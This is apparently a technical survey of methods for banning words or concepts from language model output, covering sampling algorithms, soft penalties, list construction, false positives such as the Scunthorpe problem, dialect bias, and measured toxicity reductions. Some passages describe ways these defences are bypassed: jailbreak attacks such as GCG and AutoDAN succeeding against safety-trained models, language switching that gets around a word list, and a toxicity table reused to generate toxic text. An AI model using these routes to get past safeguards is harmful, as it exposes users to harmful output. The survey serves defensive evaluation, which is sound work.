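| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
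| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The unrestricted model used the forbidden letter every time, even though the prompt prohibited it. Masking kept the letter out, but often by corrupting words that normally contain it. With "a" banned, a history of artificial intelligence contained "investiging computionl modeles", and some words used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. With "i" banned, instructions for tying a tie gave a measurement in "unches". AprAD more often used different words, such as "intelligent technology" for the field's name.

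ASAp, the most faithful method in theory, produced very little text. Its history of artificial intelligence consisted only of the words "History of Intelligence", and its instructions for tying a tie stopped at "To create". Nearly every draft contained the forbidden letter, so ASAp used up its 2,000 calls ruling out failed drafts.

Each answer had only one rater, and the scores varied widely. The gap of almost one point between masking and AprAD is probably real, but the 0.16-point gap between AprAD and no ban could easily be due to chance. Banning a vowel is far more restrictive than banning a list of slurs, because it affects a large share of English words. The garbled spellings are most relevant to replies where the model would otherwise use a banned word repeatedly.

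A second experiment by Melcer and colleagues is closer to an ordinary blacklist, because the ban rarely took effect. They blocked StarCoder2, a code-writing model, from calling nonexistent functions while it solved programming tasks. With the 15-billion-parameter version, the answers differed between methods on about a fifth of the tasks. On those, 21.4% of the programs passed their tests with no ban, 22.1% with masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. Across all tasks, AprAD needed 1.02 model calls per token and ASAp 1.11. When violations are rare, then, backtracking adds few model calls and improves results more than masking does.

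Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, tested a method that can backtrack before anything has gone wrong. Their algorithm, VGB, generates text as a random walk in which each step either adds a token or deletes the last one. In their letter-avoidance test, the weight on deleting is a constant, α, and the weight on adding is the feasible mass, the total probability of the permitted tokens. With α at 0.5, the walk deletes a token a third of the time when every token is permitted and 91% of the time when the feasible mass is 0.05. It therefore tends to back out of dead ends, whereas masking would continue with whatever permitted tokens remain.

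In one experiment, a small model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Over a broad range of α values, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those produced by masking. A larger model also assigned higher probabilities to VGB's sentences. VGB again required extra computation.

### Learning from every draft

ASAp and AprAD rule out only the bad strings that the model has already written. CARS, the method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), rules out more strings after each draft. It checks every position in the draft for tokens that the rules would have forbidden there, adds them all to a trie and subtracts their probability from later drafts. If the model writes AB in the two-token example, CARS checks the position after A and rules out AA, even though the model has not yet written it.

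One example of CARS uses simple sums such as 1+0+1. Suppose the model writes the invalid 0++. Excluding only strings that begin with 0++ lowers the probability that the next draft fails by 0.09. CARS also excludes every string that starts with a plus sign or with 0 followed by another digit, which lowers it by 0.63.

CARS samples exactly from the ideal distribution, starting with the first accepted draft. According to Parys and colleagues, the original ASAp does not, because it masks tokens while writing each draft. Its early outputs can be badly skewed, and it may take thousands of samples to approach the ideal. Melcer and colleagues describe a version of ASAp that writes its drafts without a mask, so it matches the ideal in the table above.

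On a test of turning questions into database queries, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 52.5% right with masking and 57.8% with CARS, which needed only 1.11 drafts per query. CARS needed 440 drafts to produce 100 valid XML files for software testing, while plain rejection sampling had not produced 100 after 2,000 drafts.

CARS is less suited to blacklists. It works poorly when violations come late and follow varied openings, because ruling out one opening then excludes few other drafts. A slur can appear anywhere in a reply, after any of a huge number of openings. CARS also helps most when it samples the same prompt many times, whereas a chatbot usually answers each prompt once. With a blacklist, it would probably perform much like ordinary rejection sampling, which is practical only when violations are rare.

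### Estimating what lies ahead

Another approach is to estimate h in advance with a simpler model. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) use a hidden Markov model, an older kind of text model with a limited number of internal states. They train it on text from the large model so that it roughly imitates the large model's output. Because its states are limited, the software can combine it with the automaton for the rules and compute its probability of finishing without a violation, which serves as the estimate of h.

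The estimate is rough, so Dang and colleagues correct it with sequential Monte Carlo. The software writes several versions of the text, called particles, in parallel. After each token, it weights the particles by how well they match the target distribution, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. The result approaches the target distribution as the number of particles grows, and a better estimate of h reduces the number needed. On the database-query test, eight particles gave 69.1% accuracy with the estimate and 67.2% with masking. With one particle, the estimate did worse than masking, at 56.2% against 59.8%, because its errors went uncorrected.

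Masking slowed generation by a factor of 1.08, while the look-ahead method slowed it by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. Preparing the hidden Markov model took a few hours on one graphics processor. An operator would prepare it only once for each language model, because it approximates that model and doesn't depend on the list. Adding an entry to the list would change only the automaton.

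Dang and colleagues tested function calls, database queries and sentences that had to include certain keywords, but not a list of forbidden words. Melcer and colleagues warn that such estimates become inaccurate when almost any continuation soon leads to a violation, as in a lipogram.

### Soft bans

A soft penalty makes a listed string less likely, whereas the methods so far aim to keep it out completely. The penalty's effect depends heavily on where in the word the software applies it. In the "catatonic" example, "atonic" had a probability of 98% once the model had written "cat". Subtracting 2 from its logit only lowers that to 87%. If "cat" had a probability of 5% one step earlier, when the model was choosing between it and words like "still" or "silent", the same penalty there would cut that to 0.7%.

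Penalizing "cat" everywhere would also affect cats, as described earlier. Antislop avoids this by waiting until the whole banned string is there. It then returns to the string's first token and lowers that token's probability at that one position:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion and is effectively a hard ban. The formula subtracts about 23 × s from the token's logit.

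Antislop then draws another token, using the min-p filter, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the same token comes up again, Antislop accepts it and ignores the violation at that position to prevent an endless loop.

Paech and colleagues illustrate this with "tapestry", a word that language models overuse. In their example, s is 0.2, min-p is 0.1, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", which triggers the ban. "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" has about 5% of that, below the 10% that min-p requires, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and stays in the essay.

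At a strength of 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would have fallen to about 0.0001, a fifth of that for "Mural", and the essay would probably have gone in a strange direction. The right strength depends on how much more probable the listed word is than its alternatives. In Paech and colleagues' tests, 0.4 worked best. It removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but let the model use a phrase when the prompt told it to include that phrase three times.

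This behavior is right for clichés but close to the opposite of what an operator needs for harmful output. When a user asks outright for a slur, the slur becomes the model's most likely next word, and the soft ban fails to suppress it. Soft penalties suit words that are harmful in some contexts and necessary in others, where the operator mainly wants to keep the model from using them unprompted. A string that must never appear, such as a customer's account number, needs a hard ban.

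A hard ban is a problem when there is no good alternative to the banned text. Antislop has a setting for this case that switches off the sampling filters one by one until the software finds a token that the list permits, however unlikely. The setting is off in Paech and colleagues' published configuration, so some listed strings stay in the text when the software finds no coherent replacement.

### Backtracking with thousands of entries

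Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Google's Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. The model wrote 1,000 stories under each condition. GPT-5 graded them on spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The unrestricted model scored 67.8 out of 100.

With 8,000 patterns banned, the quality score for plain token banning (a logit bias of −100) fell to 28, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent. Antislop removed every listed pattern and scored slightly higher for quality than the unrestricted model.

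The comparison somewhat overstates backtracking's advantage, because it used a crude token ban that blocked the first token of every pattern throughout the text. Paech and colleagues did not test vLLM's last-token rule, which would have left far more of the vocabulary available and would presumably have scored well above 28.

The test also provides little direct evidence about harmful output. The patterns were clichés that the model used far more often than human writers do, such as the name "Elara" and the phrase "voice barely above a whisper". Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work. Unlike with clichés, people will try to get the model to write slurs, and a judge of prose style wouldn't notice if the model had expressed a slur's meaning in other words.

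Backtracking can also handle patterns that are hard to recognize until they are finished. Paech and colleagues wrote regular expressions for sentences like "It's not X, it's Y", and Antislop removed every match from another model's output. A mask would have had to block some token in the second half of the sentence, when the first half could no longer be changed.

Backtracking slows generation. Throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second, fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Large lists can trigger hundreds of backtracks in a single text, and each one discards text already generated. The software also checked the text only after each chunk of tokens, so it often wrote well past a banned phrase before going back.

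Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Their lists consisted of phrases the model used especially often, so matches were constant. An equally long list of slurs would trigger far less backtracking in ordinary conversation. But a user who kept asking for banned words could force the server to backtrack repeatedly, so an operator would need to limit retries and refuse the request once the limit is reached.

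Backtracking also complicates streaming a reply word by word, because the software has to hold back any text that might be the start of a blacklist entry. The delay is a few tokens for a short phrase, but could be a whole sentence for a pattern that spans one.

### Where the blocked words go

In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, 98.5% of a small Gemma model's descriptions followed the rules when word stems were banned in advance, compared with 96.4% under backtracking and 91.2% when the model was only told which words to avoid.

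The other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, sometimes broke the rules of Taboo in an unexpected way, by saying the answer itself, which was not on the list of banned words. With reasoning off, it did so in 3.1% of its descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and in 17.5% under either kind of ban. With reasoning on, the figures were 2.1% for the prompt, 7.7% for the advance ban and 12.4% for backtracking. Overall, this made listing the words in the prompt more reliable than either ban, with 97.4% of descriptions within the rules.

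Blocking the obvious related words probably left the answer as one of the most natural things to write. A harm blacklist could have the same effect if the operator lists several mild terms and forgets a worse one. About 6% of the descriptions written under a ban also switched from Italian to another language, which gets around a list of Italian stems.

The descriptions still conveyed their meaning at least as well as those from the instructed model. Human players guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban and 23% of those written under instructions alone, though the samples were small. If blocking the usual words makes a model describe a thing more precisely, a blacklist of chemical names may do little to stop it from explaining how to make the chemicals.

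### Training the ban into the weights

To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues use the sampler to produce training data. Each time it backtracks, it records the token that began the banned phrase and several acceptable replacements. Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), uses these records to adjust the model until the replacements score higher than the rejected token by a set margin. A penalty on changes to other logits keeps the rest of the model's behavior roughly as it was.

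The trained Gemma model used 92% fewer of the listed patterns when the list had 2,000 entries and 83% fewer when it had 8,000. Its writing quality stayed within about one point of the original. DPO, a more common training method, removed about 81% of the patterns and lowered quality by 5 to 13 points. A larger Llama model was more fragile, so Paech and colleagues trained only its final layer, which reduced the patterns by 66%.

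A model trained this way runs at full speed, but the ban is no longer absolute and, like refusal training, is harder to inspect and update than a list.

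## What goes on the list, and what it wrongly blocks

An operator can build a blacklist by writing the entries by hand, computing a weight for every token from labeled text, having software pick the most harmful words out of examples, or describing whole subjects and using a second model to identify words that come close to them. All of these methods also block some harmless text, and the mistakes affect some subjects and groups of people much more than others.

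### Lists written by hand

The best-known public list is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company Shutterstock uses to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective and says its staff ask, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

The list was meant for search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues (2021) note in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, because users can still type it, but a chatbot that can't write the word will struggle to answer a question about contraception. Researchers nevertheless borrowed the list for language models. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used it to ban words outright from GPT-2's output.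 C4's developers used it to remove pages from their huge collection of web text for training models.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the list to March 2012. Its 2025 record gives August 2024 as the latest change. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor named after the original's initials, describes the original as no longer maintained. It merges word lists from around the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and says native speakers still need to review them. An operator who installs the whole list bans thousands of words that probably nobody on staff can read, which defeats the purpose of a list that people can check.

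### A weight for every token

Gehman and colleagues also tested vocabulary shifting, which gives every token a learned weight in place of a yes-or-no entry. At each step, the software adds this term to the model's logits:

βW·t

W is a table with one row per token and two columns, one for toxic text and one for nontoxic text. The vector t selects a column, so when the goal is nontoxic text, the software multiplies each token's nontoxic weight by β, which sets the strength, and adds the result to the token's logit. This works like a soft penalty, except that every token in the vocabulary has its own value and tokens typical of nontoxic text get a boost.

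To learn the weights, Gehman and colleagues took web documents that the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, had rated among the most and least toxic 2%. GPT-2 predicted these documents token by token, with the matching column of W added to its logits, and training adjusted only W to improve the predictions. A token therefore gets a negative nontoxic weight if it appears less often in nontoxic documents than GPT-2 predicts.

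A token that appears half as often as expected would get a weight of about ln(1/2), or −0.69. Gehman and colleagues multiply the weight by a factor β, which they set to 3. The result, −2.08, makes the token an eighth as likely relative to a token with zero weight. A slur with a weight of −3 would become about 8,000 times less likely. The shift made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.04 to 19.00.

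*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) objects that vocabulary shifting has much the same flaw as a word list, because each token's weight stays the same whatever the sentence is about. This is easy to see in a newer, related method from An, Park and colleagues (2026), described in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, which skips the training and counts how often each token appears in toxic and nontoxic text. The method takes the difference between the token's log-odds in the two sets and divides it by the standard error, which is large for rare words.

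The highest-scoring toxic token is "you", ahead of every swear word. "Her" comes sixth, and the top 50 also include "black", "woman", "women" and several anatomical terms. This is partly because people insult each other in the second person, and partly because dividing by the standard error favors common words. Suppose "you" appears 20,000 times in the toxic text and 10,000 times in an equal amount of nontoxic text, while a slur appears 200 times and 5 times. The slur is 40 times as common in the toxic text and "you" only twice as common, but "you" scores about 57 and the slur about 8, because the score measures the certainty of the difference rather than its size. An operator building a blacklist this way would do better to rank words by the size of the difference and use the score only to discard differences that could be due to chance.

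An and colleagues use their table to boost tokens, not to blacklist them. Their software adds 1.5 to the logits of half of the model's 100 most likely tokens, choosing the half that scores highest for the style the user wants. The result depends on the scores. When the researchers steered toward elementary-level English with the table for another reading level, the share of texts at the right level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The same experiment shows that a table of toxic tokens can be used in reverse to produce toxic text, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Their toxicity test counted toxic text as a success when that was the target, so it doesn't measure how much harm the method prevents.

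### Words taken from harmful examples

An operator who already has examples of harmful text can try to work out which words make it harmful. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, describe a deletion score for this:

ΔP(w) = f(X) − f(X without w)

Here f(X) is the toxicity score of the text X, and the second term is the score after removing the word w. Li and colleagues compute f by averaging an outside classifier's score with the model's own judgment of whether the text is harmful. Suppose an insulting sentence scores 0.90. Removing "idiot" lowers the score to 0.35, so "idiot" has a deletion score of 0.55. Removing "are" lowers the score only to 0.88, so "are" has a deletion score of 0.02.

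The method is simple but can miss harmful words when a sentence contains more than one. If a sentence contains two slurs, it is still toxic after the software removes either one, so both get low scores. Li and colleagues make their final choice of target word using the model's internal activations and the word's probability rather than the deletion score.

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model, GPT-4, to pick out the words or phrases that contribute most to the harm in a request. The paper applies this method to 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

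Li and colleagues use the words for unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it stops producing certain content. Wang and colleagues use them for model editing, a targeted change to a few layers that makes the chosen words trigger a refusal. Neither paper builds a blacklist, so it is an inference that either method would produce good entries for one. The deletion score seems the better fit because it works on the model's replies. A request for bomb-making instructions yields the word "bomb", but the instructions themselves might mention only household products and a timer, so banning "bomb" wouldn't stop them.

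Wang and colleagues repeated the edit with an arbitrary word from each request, the third from the end, in place of the harmful one. GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request to get past a model's safety training, then succeeded at most 3% of the time on any of four test sets, almost as rarely as with the harmful words. But the model scored only 5.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.31 when edited with the harmful words and 6.89 when unedited. An operator who tests a blacklist only on harmful prompts could easily miss poorly chosen entries that do similar damage to ordinary conversation.

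### Entries that describe a concept

DIESEL, a method from Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), lets the operator write entries in plain language, such as "Hate Speech" or "Making Drugs". The software compares the reply with each entry using a sentence embedder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

At each step, DIESEL takes the model's five most likely next tokens, adds each one to the reply so far, and runs the five resulting texts through the embedder. It then computes the cosine similarity between each text and every concept on the list. This is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A candidate's safety score, γ, is 1 minus its similarity to the closest concept. Finally, DIESEL reranks the candidates by this formula and picks the highest:

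S = P + α × d × γ

P is the token's original probability, α is a constant that Ganon and colleagues set to 15, and d is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores among the five candidates. If even the safest candidate scores below 0.6, DIESEL stops and returns a refusal.

Suppose the model is about to write "bomb", with a probability of 0.80 and a safety score of 0.60. The safest alternative is "time", with a probability of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.85. The gap in safety scores is 0.25, so "bomb" gets 0.80 + 15 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 3.05 and "time" gets 3.24, and DIESEL picks "time". This resembles one of the published examples, in which a model asked for instructions to build a bomb from household items offered instructions for a time machine. If "bomb" had a safety score of 0.75, the gap would be only 0.10, and "bomb" would score higher, at 1.9 to 1.3 for "time".

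The formula gives the safest candidate an advantage of α × d² over the least safe one. Once the gap exceeds about 0.26, that advantage is greater than 1, and the safest candidate wins however unlikely it was. But the embedder reads the whole reply, so each new token probably changes the numbers less as the reply gets longer. The gap then shrinks, the original probabilities mostly determine which candidate wins, and the refusal cutoff provides most of the protection. Ganon and colleagues found that the number of candidates, from 1 to 20, made little difference to their results. Since a single candidate leaves nothing to rerank, this also suggests that the cutoff matters a great deal. Reranking does contribute, though, since raising α to 15 reduced successful attacks.

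Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL on three safety-trained chat models with four jailbreak methods. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe reply, first without DIESEL and then with it. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged whether each reply was unsafe.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 93% → 22% | 88% → 24% | 91% → 35% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 19% | 93% → 15% | 69% → 19% |
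| DeepInception | 5% → 2% | 44% → 12% | 54% → 19% |
| GCG | 7% → 5% | 65% → 20% | 90% → 40% |

These are large reductions, although a reply can count as safe and still be useless. For example, one hateful speech stopped after "hat", the first three letters of "hate". On a version of Llama 3 without safety training, between 24% and 52% of replies in the five most common categories of harm were still unsafe.

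DIESEL multiplied running time by 1.27 on Llama 3 and by about 2 on the other two models. RAIN, a method in which the model repeatedly evaluates and revises its own drafts, multiplied it by 9 to 23. DIESEL adds a roughly fixed amount of time per token, so the relative slowdown should be smaller for larger models.

Accuracy on three question-answering tests fell by at most two percentage points, but this is weak evidence about false positives. Ganon and colleagues used only 50 questions for two of the tests, and all three mostly cover general knowledge and reading comprehension. A better test would use harmless questions close to the forbidden concepts, such as how a virus spreads or which drugs are safe in pregnancy.

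Such questions could well cause trouble, because the most effective entries were also the vaguest. Ganon and colleagues compared three lists on Mistral under the AutoDAN attack, which succeeded 80% of the time in this test without DIESEL. Eleven descriptions based on OpenAI's moderation categories reduced that to 66%, and 12 long definitions from an industry safety group reduced it to 36%. A list of 42 short names, including "Virus", "Drugs" and "Sex", reduced it to 20%, and all three lists together reduced it to 8%. "Virus" is listed next to "Malware", so it presumably means a computer virus, but the embedder will also score a reply about influenza as similar to it.

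Concepts cover synonyms and other languages better than words do. In tests with prompts in six languages, English entries reduced unsafe replies in every language, sometimes as much as translated entries did. The method works less well on subjects that have no distinctive vocabulary. Ganon and colleagues give misinformation as an example, since a false claim can read much like a true one. Even with a concrete subject, the effect can be modest. When they listed 19 horror-related words, such as "ghost" and "blood", and asked for horror stories, a judging model rated the stories less frightening in 38% of cases.

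An operator can read a list of concepts as easily as a list of words, but can't tell from it which words the software will suppress, because that depends on the embedder, the rest of the reply and the other candidates at each step.

### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter prevented residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem, and it still happens. In October 2026, the game publisher Chaosium said it was renaming Shub-Niggurath, a god from horror fiction, largely because content filters were flagging the name as a racial slur.

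Matching only whole words prevents these mistakes, but it doesn't help when the word itself has another meaning. In 2006, a Manchester man's emails objecting to a planning application did not reach the council because they used the word "erection" for a building. In 2020, the software for an online paleontology conference blocked the word "bone".

A token blacklist can block "Scunthorpe", depending partly on how the tokenizer splits the name. If a split falls in the middle of the obscene word inside the name, a list of token IDs misses that word.

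The mistake can also be harder to notice than in an email filter. A sender whose message bounces knows that something went wrong, but a logit-level ban may give the user a misspelling or a different town with no sign that a filter was involved. Yahoo Mail had a similar problem in 2001, when a security filter replaced "eval", a programming command, with "review" and turned "medieval" into "medireview".

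### A drug name under three rules

Many words are dangerous in some conversations and necessary in others. For example, doctors use fentanyl, a strong opioid, for surgery and severe pain, and dealers press it into counterfeit pills. Suppose an operator blacklists the word. The table shows invented probabilities that the model writes "fentanyl" at a given point in three replies. The soft penalty subtracts 3 from the logit, and the context rule applies a hard ban only when the request suggests misuse.

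| Request | No rule | Hard ban | Soft penalty of 3 | Context rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks which drug is in a pain patch | 0.90 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| A user asks what to put in counterfeit pills | 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| A user asks for a story about a party | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The hard ban on "fentanyl" creates a new danger in the nurse's case. If the next most likely word is "morphine", the model writes the wrong drug name. Fentanyl is roughly 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, so a correct dose of one would be badly wrong for the other. Refusing to answer would be safer than substituting a word.

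With the soft penalty, the nurse also gets a wrong or evasive answer more than two-thirds of the time, while about half of the replies to the request about counterfeit pills still contain the name. The penalty works best on the story, where the name was unlikely and mattered least.

The context rule has the best results in the table only because they are calculated as if it classified every request correctly. In practice, the rule might check for the drug's name together with a phrase like "pill press", or use a classifier that reads the whole request. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and that one in a thousand requests about fentanyl is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 ordinary ones. More than nine in ten of its bans would be mistakes, but it would still affect far fewer ordinary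 requests than a hard ban, which would affect all 99,900.

Once a context rule has identified a harmful request, refusing the request makes more sense than removing the drug's name from the answer, because the model can still explain the procedure without the name.

An operator can catch the worst entries before deploying them by adapting a check from Wang and colleagues. To protect ordinary uses of each harmful word, they included the question "What is X?" and penalized any change in the model's answer. An operator could ask the same question with a proposed ban switched on to quickly see whether the model can still explain, for example, what fentanyl is.

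### Whose words the list removes

False positives don't affect everyone equally. The clearest evidence comes from C4, whose makers discarded every web page containing any word on the Shutterstock list. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

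They also estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English (the dialect names are from the model's creators). Pages containing words for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages containing the other identity terms they checked. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

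The dialect figures come from a model trained on tweets, which may misjudge other web pages. If it treats certain swear words or reclaimed slurs as signs of African American English, it will exaggerate the link between the dialect and the list. The rates also don't carry over directly to a token blacklist, because one listed word was enough to remove an entire page from C4, whereas a logit-level ban removes only the word. But the ban would still block those words when a language model quoted a novel, wrote dialogue or answered a question about a slur's history. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive a word is depends on who says it and to whom, which a list can't record. They recommend against using blocklists to filter web pages for training data.

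Learned weights can reproduce the same bias even if no one lists any words. Gehman and colleagues found that the Perspective API tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with features of African American English. The correlations were fairly weak, at 0.16 for the prompts in their dataset and 0.21 for the text that followed them. But those scores supplied the labels for vocabulary shifting, so its weights probably penalize some ordinary words from the dialect, though Gehman and colleagues did not test this. An and colleagues report high toxic scores for "black" and "woman" from the same dataset, which suggests that the problem persists in 2026.

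Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how four methods of reducing toxicity affect GPT-2's output. None of them was a word ban. The one called "filtering" generates ten replies and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic. The closest to a token blacklist is GeDi, which uses a second, smaller model to adjust the probability of each next token.

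They tested the models on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As they increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Another method, PPLM, steers the model's internal activations away from toxicity. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

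Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more after prompts in African American English, where the models were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the labeled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as signs of toxicity. A handwritten list avoids this training error, but its author can make the same mistake by adding an identity term because it often appears in abuse. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2018 could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

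The experiments used an old, small model, and the factor of 400 comes from a very strong setting, so the gap may be much smaller in current systems. An operator can measure the gap for a blacklist by running matched prompts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, then comparing how often the ban changes the reply.

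## How much harmful output a blacklist stops

In the two clearest tests of word bans on toxic text, one ban barely helped and the other roughly halved the share of prompts that led to toxic output.

### A word ban on GPT-2

The older test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages. Each quarter of the toxicity scale supplied 25,000 of the sentences, so hostile text is far more common in the set than on the web. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

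The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, which Perspective defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. It doesn't measure severity, so a text that scores 0.9 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but isn't necessarily worse.

The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, and they reported two measures. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

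The ban covered the Shutterstock list and used the last-token rule. The table gives the toxicity probability for the ban and for some of the alternatives.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word ban | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The ban also lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.75 to 0.68 on toxic prompts and from 0.51 to 0.48 on the others.

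These measures describe the worst of 25 outputs, while a chatbot's user usually sees one. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, a drop in toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.81 would mean that the share of individual continuations that were toxic fell from about 8.1% to about 6.4%. The ban would then have prevented roughly a fifth of toxic continuations, which is better than the table suggests but still modest.

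PPLM, which steers the model's internal activations, looks better in the table than it should because it had fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation. It took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers ran it on only 10,000 prompts and generated 10 continuations for each instead of 25. If all toxic prompts carried the same risk, PPLM's 0.49 on them would become 0.81 over 25 continuations, the same as the word ban. Prompts differ in risk, so the real figure is probably lower, but the gap on toxic prompts could be much smaller than the table suggests. On the other prompts, PPLM's 0.17 would become 0.37 at most, still below the ban's 0.43.

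### A word ban on Llama-2

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested adding a word ban to their own method, SASA, which works like a soft penalty that depends on context. They first ran about two million human-labeled comments through the language model and used its internal representations to find a boundary between toxic and nontoxic text. As the model writes, SASA measures how far each candidate token would put the text from the boundary, and on which side. It then raises the logits of the candidates that would put the text furthest on the nontoxic side. A constant, β, sets the strength of this adjustment.

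The combined test used a blacklist of 403 words from the English part of the Shutterstock list. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters again generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, Llama-2-70b, so a lower figure generally means more fluent text.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
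|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| SASA, β = 10 | 0.829 | 0.942 | 5.72 |
| SASA, β = 10, with word ban | 0.517 | 0.495 | 14.15 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.20 |
| SASA, β = 500, with word ban | 0.178 | 0.080 | 19.66 |

Ko and colleagues did not report results for the ban alone, but the weakest SASA setting, β = 10, approximates it. SASA by itself hardly reduced toxicity at that setting, so the ban probably accounts for most of the fall from 0.942 to 0.495.

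The ban also raised perplexity from 5.72 to 14.15. Some increase is unavoidable, because the ban removes words that the larger model expects. If a swearword had a probability of 95%, any replacement would have at most 5%, and that one swap would raise the perplexity of a 20-token text by at least 16%, from 5.72 to about 6.6. It would take about six such swaps to reach 14.15. The ban therefore probably also damaged text other than the swearwords, unless a few badly garbled continuations pulled up the average.

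SASA at a stronger setting without a word ban did better on all three measures than SASA at the weak setting with a ban. If an operator can use a method that takes context into account, a word ban is a poor substitute for it. The ban is more useful as an addition, since at β = 500 it still cut toxicity probability from 0.447 to 0.080. Some of SASA's remaining failures were ordinary sentences with a single swearword, which a list catches easily.

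### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is the choice of prompts. Ko and colleagues used the "challenging" part of *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 1,200 prompts for which each of the original study's five unmodified models had produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts are toxic themselves, while others are harmless but lead into a common crude phrase. One ends with "I'm starting to think she's full", which many writers would finish with "of" and a swearword.

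A word ban is well suited to such prompts. Perspective also scores different kinds of toxicity separately, and Ko and colleagues report that Llama-2's output on these prompts scores 0.93 for profanity, compared with 0.31 for threats and 0.25 for identity attacks. A list of swearwords can remove much of the toxicity when most of it is swearing.

Even so, a ban doesn't make these prompts safe. In the original study, 327 of them led every model, including GPT-2 with the word ban, to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more.

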